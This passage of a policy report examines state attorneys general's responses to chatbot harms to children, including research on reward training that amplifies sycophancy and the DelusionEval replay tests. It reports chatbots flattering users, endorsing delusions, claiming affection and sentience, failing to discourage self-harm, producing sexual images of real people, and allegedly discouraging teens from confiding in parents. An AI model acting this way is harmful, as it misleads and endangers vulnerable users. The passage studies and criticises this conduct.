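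Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a chatbot more sycophantic. In an idealized version of the training, the probability of each reply changes like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

β measures how strongly the developer trains the chatbot toward high scores. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correction. If β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so the chatbot agrees about 40% of the time. If corrections score higher, the same training makes it more truthful. If the chatbot initially never agrees with the claim, this training won't make it start agreeing.

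The outcome depends on what the reward model has learned from human raters, who may choose the reply that agrees with the user because it feels kinder or because they share the user's mistake.

To see how often this happens, Shapira and his co-authors took factual questions and added pressure from a user who favored a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30-40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several chatbot replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on prompts where corrections scored higher.

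The attorneys general were therefore right about the mechanism, though their claim that this training "is known to encourage" agreement over truth is too broad. The experiment also used factual questions, which are very different from conversations with a user who thinks a chatbot has a soul. It can't show that such training contributed to any of the six deaths.

One of the sixteen demands was to train the human raters about sycophancy, which addresses its source in the raters' bias. Shapira and colleagues think that removing human bias is often infeasible, and propose lowering the reward for replies that agree with a user's false belief. They proved that this is the smallest change that stops the training from adding sycophancy, but did not test it on a chatbot. The method also requires software that can reliably detect agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief.

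### Do chatbots reinforce delusions?

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurement. It draws on chat logs from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, from using chatbots. It uses 589 excerpts from these logs, usually about 20 messages long, in which the original chatbot showed behavior the researchers wanted to study.

They then replayed the conversations to newer models. Each model received the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. Every test used the original transcript, so the model's replies from earlier tests were not included. Another model, GPT-5.1, checked the replies for 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion, telling users that their ideas were very important, and discouraging self-harm. In earlier checks, this method's results matched human reviewers' judgments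 about 78% of the time.

| Source of the replies | Delusional behavior | Sycophantic behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% |

Every model did better than the original transcripts on both measures, and GPT-5.4 did much better. It also discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the relevant tests, compared with 25.0% in the transcripts. But newer and larger models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviors, such as expressing romantic affection, in 27.0% of tests, about twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

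When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation. This fits OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The December letter included a demand for safety tests but no required length for the test conversations, so a company's chatbot could pass a short test and still fail in a longer conversation.

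The researchers deliberately chose harmful conversations from a small group, so these percentages are not rates for ordinary use. The selection also makes the improvement over the original transcripts look larger than it is. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it did far better when tested again. It may also have done better because the test left out features of the real product, such as memory of earlier chats, in which case the results may understate the danger. The study did not focus on children, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models than the ones it tested.

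Replaying a transcript can't show how a user would have responded to a better reply. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modeled how users and chatbots influenced each other in the logs of 19 people who had relatively severe delusional episodes, and found that the user and the chatbot amplified each other's false beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations were about twice as long when chatbots used certain tactics. Every participant had a chatbot that claimed affection for them and misrepresented its own sentience or abilities. The tactics may have kept people talking, but a longer conversation also gives a chatbot more chances to use them.

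### The letter to xAI, January 23, 2026

Jackson's next letter was about sexual images made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses, and Grok posted many of the results publicly. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Demanding xAI Stop* (2026) cites a New York Times estimate that Grok generated and posted 4.4 million images in nine days, and that at least 41% of them, or at least 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

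Jackson and the attorneys general of Connecticut, Utah and Pennsylvania led the letter from 35 attorneys general, according to *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2026). "This is about basic dignity," he said in his own statement. He told xAI to ban the creation of such images and remove existing ones, and called the use of Grok to harass and demean women "entirely predictable". The statement is his sharpest in these months, but it does not mention children.

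The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* quotes the joint letter as saying that, "Most alarmingly", Grok had altered images of children to show them "in minimal clothing and sexual situations". Data Privacy and Security Insider's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026) quotes the letter's further reference to photorealistic images of "very young" people engaged in sexual activity. The attorneys general treated some of this as intentional, pointing to Grok's "spicy mode" and calling some of its behavior "a feature, not a bug".

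They asked xAI to explain how it would:

- stop Grok from producing nonconsensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material, and not merely put the function behind a paywall
- eliminate the images it had already made
- suspend users who had created them and report them to the authorities where appropriate
- let X users control whether Grok can edit their content

The second demand matters because turning off the tools does not help a person whose picture is already circulating. The signatories told xAI that it "must do more than disable" the tools, and complained that X had not acted on some removal requests. The federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to honor such requests since May 2026.

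xAI had made its main changes before the letter arrived. X's first official response, on January 3, blamed users and threatened to suspend them, as Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported. On January 14 the company said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, for paying subscribers too. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X Says It Will Sort of Crack Down* described the fix as partial, with different rules for users who tagged the Grok account and those who opened the separate Grok tab. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) noted reports that the editing restriction was not yet working.

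xAI also met with a group of attorneys general. By January 23 the coalition accepted that the changes appeared to have reduced the number of sexualized images, but wanted proof that they would last. The letter can't take credit for that reduction. Public anger and government investigations are likelier causes.

California did not join the coalition. It opened its own investigation and, on January 16, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). Singer and colleagues noted that most of the states that signed the joint letter had not announced a formal investigation.

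### How the three harms differ

Sexual images of real people are the easiest of these harms for a company to recognize. A request to undress someone in a photograph is suspicious whoever makes it, and if the photograph shows a child, consent can't make the result acceptable. The law is also clearest here, since many states have criminalized AI-generated sexual images of children. But the victim may never have used Grok. Parental controls, age checks and on-screen warnings protect the user, so they do little to help a girl whose classmate uploads her picture.

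In August, the attorneys general condemned "intimate entanglements with flirty chatbots" in a letter published by the National Association of Attorneys General. In these sexual conversations, the child is the user. The same role-play may be lawful for an adult, so a company can recognize such a case only if it knows the user's age.

Reinforcement of false beliefs is harder to recognize than self-harm content or sexual images, and knowing the user's age doesn't solve that problem. Telling someone "You're not crazy" may comfort an anxious person but harm someone who is becoming psychotic. To tell the difference, a chatbot company might have to read weeks of messages, which would mean closely monitoring private conversations. Even then it could be wrong, because a strange belief is not necessarily a delusion. Adults are also free to hold false beliefs and talk about them, so a broad state ban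 on "delusional outputs" would face much stronger free speech objections than a ban on sexual images of children.

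## What Jackson says companies owe young users

The letters to companies were mostly about what they should stop doing. The evidence for Jackson's view of what they owe a child who uses a chatbot comes from a task force he set up with AI companies, a statement on an executive order, a letter against a bill in Congress, and the bankruptcy of Character.AI. He wants companies to have a legal duty to protect children and states to be free to enforce it. He has been much vaguer about what a company should do when a particular child is in trouble.

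### The AI Task Force

Jackson and Derek Brown, Utah's Republican attorney general, announced the task force on November 13, 2025, with OpenAI and Microsoft as partners. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025) gives it three aims:

- work with police, experts and others to spot new problems with AI
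- develop "basic safeguards" that AI developers should follow, especially to protect children
- create a standing forum where attorneys general can follow AI and coordinate their responses

The announcement did not name any safeguards. In June 2026, Jackson's department still described the task force as developing them. Duffy reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft team up with state law enforcers* that any safeguards it develops will technically be voluntary. Jackson told her that "Congress has left a vacuum" and that it made sense for attorneys general to try to fill it. He also said the task force differs from "a group of think tanks coming together" because its members can take companies to court.

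The obvious objection to the task force is that OpenAI and Microsoft are helping to write their own rules, less than three months after both received the August letter. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products. That article is about legislation, not the task force, but companies have the same incentive in both cases.

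The record of voluntary commitments is also poor. JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, reviewed the evidence in August 2026. Its report, *AI Chatbots* (2026), concludes that voluntary commitments by social media companies have been "largely ineffective at addressing harms", and that AI companies haven't shown enough commitment to confirming safety on their own. The first finding is about social media, and chatbot companies have a more mixed record. Character.AI and OpenAI added protections for minors, but those protections had gaps.

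The best argument for cooperation is that the companies know far more than the states about how their models fail. A voluntary standard can also take effect quickly and nationwide, with less risk of a free speech challenge. It might help Jackson in court too, because a company that publicly promised to follow the safeguards and then ignored them could face a deception claim under Section 75-1.1. But this would only work if the safeguards were public and specific enough to test. Cooperation is a reasonable addition to enforcement but a poor substitute for it, partly because the task force can't force a company to hand over documents, which Jackson's office can do in an investigation.

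### The executive order

President Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. The next day, in the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Statement on AI Executive Order* (2025), Jackson repeated the argument of the November letter to Congress, saying the order "gets the sequence backward" and could leave the country with "zero safeguards against AI abuse".

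Jackson conceded that "overregulation has risks", and he did not object to federal rules as such. "Let's see Congress actually pass a national AI framework, then let's talk," he said. He credited North Carolina's General Assembly with putting "basic safeguards" in place, but he did not name a law or mention children or chatbots.

The omission matters because the order exempted "child safety protections", according to JCOTS, which says several states focused their bills on minors for this reason. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws. Jackson's fear has therefore not come true for children who use chatbots, though a law to protect adults from delusional outputs would not clearly fit the exemption.

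### Does the KIDS Act deny a duty to protect children?

Six months later, Jackson opposed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, a bill before the House that would set national rules for children's safety online. It covers social media, video games, pornography sites, data brokers and chatbots. A House committee had approved an early version in March 2026 by 28 votes to 24, with every Democrat against, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*.

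On May 26, 44 attorneys general asked congressional leaders to reject the bill. The National Association of Attorneys General lists Connecticut, Hawaii, Ohio and Tennessee as the lead states and North Carolina as a signatory. Jackson publicized the letter on June 3. "This bill says tech platforms have no legal duty to protect children," he said in the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Opposes Federal Bill* (2026). He added that it would "wipe out" North Carolina's existing laws.

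The first claim is broader than the bill's text. The Congressional Record (2026) prints the version the House passed on June 29. Section 213 requires social media platforms to have reasonable policies on four kinds of harm to minors: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, the sale or use of drugs, alcohol and similar products, and financial deception. It also says that nothing in this requirement may be construed to "impose a duty of care", which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others.

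So the platforms would have some legal duties to children, including protective default settings and tools for parents, but no general duty covering harms such as eating disorders or suicide. The disclaimer applies only to platforms built mainly for sharing users' content, so it probably doesn't cover a stand-alone chatbot such as ChatGPT. But the bill's chatbot rules don't create a duty of care either.

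Jackson's second claim was stronger when he made it. In March, the American Association for Justice (AAJ), which represents trial lawyers, had explained how a federal clause could defeat state lawsuits. A negligence claim requires that the company owed the child a duty. AAJ (2026) argued that if federal law denies that duty and overrides conflicting state law, no negligence claim is left to preserve.

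House negotiators then revised the bill, and the version that passed overrides state law only where state law conflicts with it. It leaves state contract, tort and product liability law in place and lets states give minors "greater protection". Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated it with the Republican Brett Guthrie, called it "a floor, not a ceiling". He told the House that attorneys general could continue their suits against chatbot providers, including those based on consumer protection laws. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called the preemption "appropriately narrow", according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026).

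Jackson's warning therefore doesn't apply to the revised bill. This is slightly uncertain because the list of protected state laws leaves out consumer protection statutes such as Section 75-1.1. Those statutes would probably survive as greater protection for minors, but a company could dispute that.

Some of his department's other objections are also out of date or overstated. It wrote that the states' role in enforcement was "on paper only", but under the revised bill attorneys general could sue for injunctions and damages. However, the Federal Trade Commission could intervene, and a state couldn't sue over violations that a pending federal case already covered. The department also complained that companies could do market research on minors. The House version bans this unless the research serves only to improve safety, privacy or transparency, or a law requires it.

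Its objection about chatbots still applies because the bill exempts a service whose chat function is "incidental" to its main purpose. The exemption makes sense for a shop's help chat, but Meta could argue that the assistant inside Instagram is incidental to a social network.

The bill's supporters argued that children should not have to wait for a better one. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, refused to tell families to wait for "a perfect bill that may never come". Kim Schrier, a Democrat and pediatrician from Washington State, supported it while still calling for a duty of care. Their argument is good for a bill that allows stronger state laws, but it was much weaker for the March version. *Vote No on the KIDS Act*, by the campaign group Issue One, objects that chatbot companies would only need to have "reasonable policies" on a few issues and suggest a break after three hours.

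The House passed its kids online safety package 267 to 117, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, a lead sponsor of the Senate's rival Kids Online Safety Act, called the House version "dead in the Senate". In August, a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own, including measures on chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The two chambers had not agreed on a version at that point.

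Jackson has clearly objected to a law without a duty to protect children, but it is less clear whether he supports the duty in the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to use "reasonable care" to avoid harming minors. MediaPost's *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills* (2026) describes this as a duty on social media platforms, so it may not apply to chatbots. North Carolina also did not sign an earlier letter, listed by NAAG (2026), in which 40 attorneys general endorsed the bill.

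### Character.AI's bankruptcy

On October 14, 2026, 40 attorneys general, including North Carolina's, filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy case. The notice concerns the company's duty to children after they have used its product. A company that sells its assets in bankruptcy may sell its customer data, and Character.AI holds private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. The Illinois Attorney General notes that some of Character.AI's characters presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. A child might tell such a character things she would not post on Instagram.

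The states asked for protections in any sale and reserved the right to challenge a sale or bankruptcy plan. They objected that a buyer could lift Character.AI's limits on minors. That is the best practical argument against relying on voluntary safeguards, which last only as long as the company's owners want them to.

Jackson himself raised concerns about what could happen to users' private information, Lee (2026) reported on October 20 in *Attorney General Jeff Jackson raises concerns about user data*.

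Deleting the conversations would protect users best, but it could also destroy evidence of what the chatbots told children. The states might do better to ask that the records be sealed, made available only to courts and investigators, and deleted once the cases are over.

### If a 13-year-old confides in a chatbot

Jackson has backed duties that would help, in different ways, a 13-year-old girl who tells a chatbot that she has been cutting herself. One of them is the duty that, according to the August 2025 letter, companies owe to children as consumers.

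| Source of the duty | What the company would owe her | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection law | Honest claims to her and her parents about the chatbot's safety | Gives no specific rule for the reply |
| Task force safeguards | Whatever the companies agree to | No penalty of their own |
| Duty of care | Reasonable steps to notice the danger, avoid encouraging it and direct her to help | A court may decide what was reasonable only after she is hurt |
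| Protections in the Character.AI sale | Privacy for her messages, and limits that a buyer can't remove | Apply to only one company |

The KIDS Act would give her a more specific right than any of these. If a chatbot company knew or should have known she was under 17, it would have to show her how to contact a crisis line when she brought up "suicide or suicidal ideation". The rule might not apply if she wrote about cutting herself but said she did not want to die. The bill also requires policies on sexual exploitation, gambling and drugs, but not on self-harm. Jackson was right that the bill was weak, though he doesn't say in his own statements what the chatbot should tell her.

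They also leave open whether the company should tell her parents. An alert might save her life, but it might also stop her from confiding in the chatbot or put her in danger if a parent is abusive. A rule could limit alerts to signs of serious danger and have a trained person check them first, but that person would have to read her messages.

The GUARD Act, a Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley, would go further by banning AI companions for everyone under 18. Jackson does not call for such a ban in any of the statements discussed here. A ban might not help this girl, since she could be talking to ChatGPT rather than a companion. JCOTS found that it makes little sense for policy to separate companions from other chatbots that people use for companionship.

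### The dispute over age checks

Jackson's department criticized the KIDS Act because most platforms would not have to verify users' ages, but it did not say which method of age assurance it preferred. A company can ask for a birth date, estimate age from a face or behavior, or require an identity document. Users can easily lie about their birth date. Identity documents are accurate, but requiring them gives the company sensitive data about all users, including adults.

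The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argued in detail against such requirements in August 2026. Its paper, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, recommends a "child flag" instead. Parents would set it once on a device, which would then signal to apps that the user is underage. Nobody else would have to prove their age.

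ITIF also opposes limits on content. Lawmakers would have to define harmful conversations, which may violate the First Amendment, and companies afraid of lawsuits would block too much. The chatbot might refuse to discuss self-harm at all with the girl in the example. ITIF makes the same objection to a duty of care, which it calls vague. It wrongly treats the KIDS Act as containing such a duty. ITIF prefers parental controls, digital literacy, crisis referrals and industry standards.

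The child flag is a good idea, but it is opt-in and would not protect a child whose parents never set it or who borrows an adult's phone. Industry standards have the same problem as the task force's safeguards. JCOTS instead recommends laws that target design features, such as those that prolong conversations or make a chatbot seem human. Such laws would avoid some of the free speech problems, though not all, since a chatbot's design affects what it writes. JCOTS also admits there is little evidence yet that particular features cause harm across the population.

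ITIF is least convincing on sycophancy. It cites a study showing that people prefer sycophantic models even when the models give bad advice, and treats this as a reason not to regulate such models. But if people prefer models that give them bad advice, their preferences are a poor guide to safety.

Both sides support crisis referrals, which don't depend much on age checks. A chatbot can offer a crisis line to anyone who mentions self-harm, and an adult loses very little by seeing it. Age matters more for parental alerts, parental consent and romantic role-play. Jackson could therefore ask companies for a good response to self-harm before the dispute over age checks is settled.

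### Other states sued OpenAI

While Jackson was signing letters and working with OpenAI, other attorneys general sued the company, starting with Florida in June 2026. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the suit also names chief executive Sam Altman as a defendant and alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks.

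Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate suits on October 14, the same day as the Character.AI notice. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Arizona's complaint is especially relevant to the example of the 13-year-old because, according to the Associated Press, it alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities.

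Oregon sued OpenAI on November 17, seeking at least $2.035 billion. OpenAI lets children aged 13 and over use ChatGPT with a parent's consent, but Oregon alleges that the company often fails to confirm that consent. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) also reports the state's allegation that ChatGPT for Teens did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide or self-harm. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for teenagers and will keep improving them.

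North Carolina does not appear to have sued any chatbot company as of early December 2026. In June, Jackson's department listed only its suits against Meta and TikTok. His statements on the executive order and the KIDS Act praised North Carolina's existing laws but did not endorse a chatbot bill in the state legislature.

Jackson may have good reasons to wait before suing. His office could be investigating in private, and the state Supreme Court's decision on TikTok may determine how easily he can sue a company based elsewhere. Party loyalty doesn't explain much, since the attorneys general of Arizona and Oregon are also Democrats. He also doesn't need a local tragedy to sue. Oregon's Dan Rayfield said that no specific incident in his state had led to the suit.

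The task force puts Jackson in an awkward position, because suing OpenAI would mean suing a partner. There is no evidence that this has held him back, and he presented the task force as a way to make joint legal action easier. But the task force can only ask OpenAI to agree to changes to ChatGPT, while the states that sued the company can ask a judge to order them.
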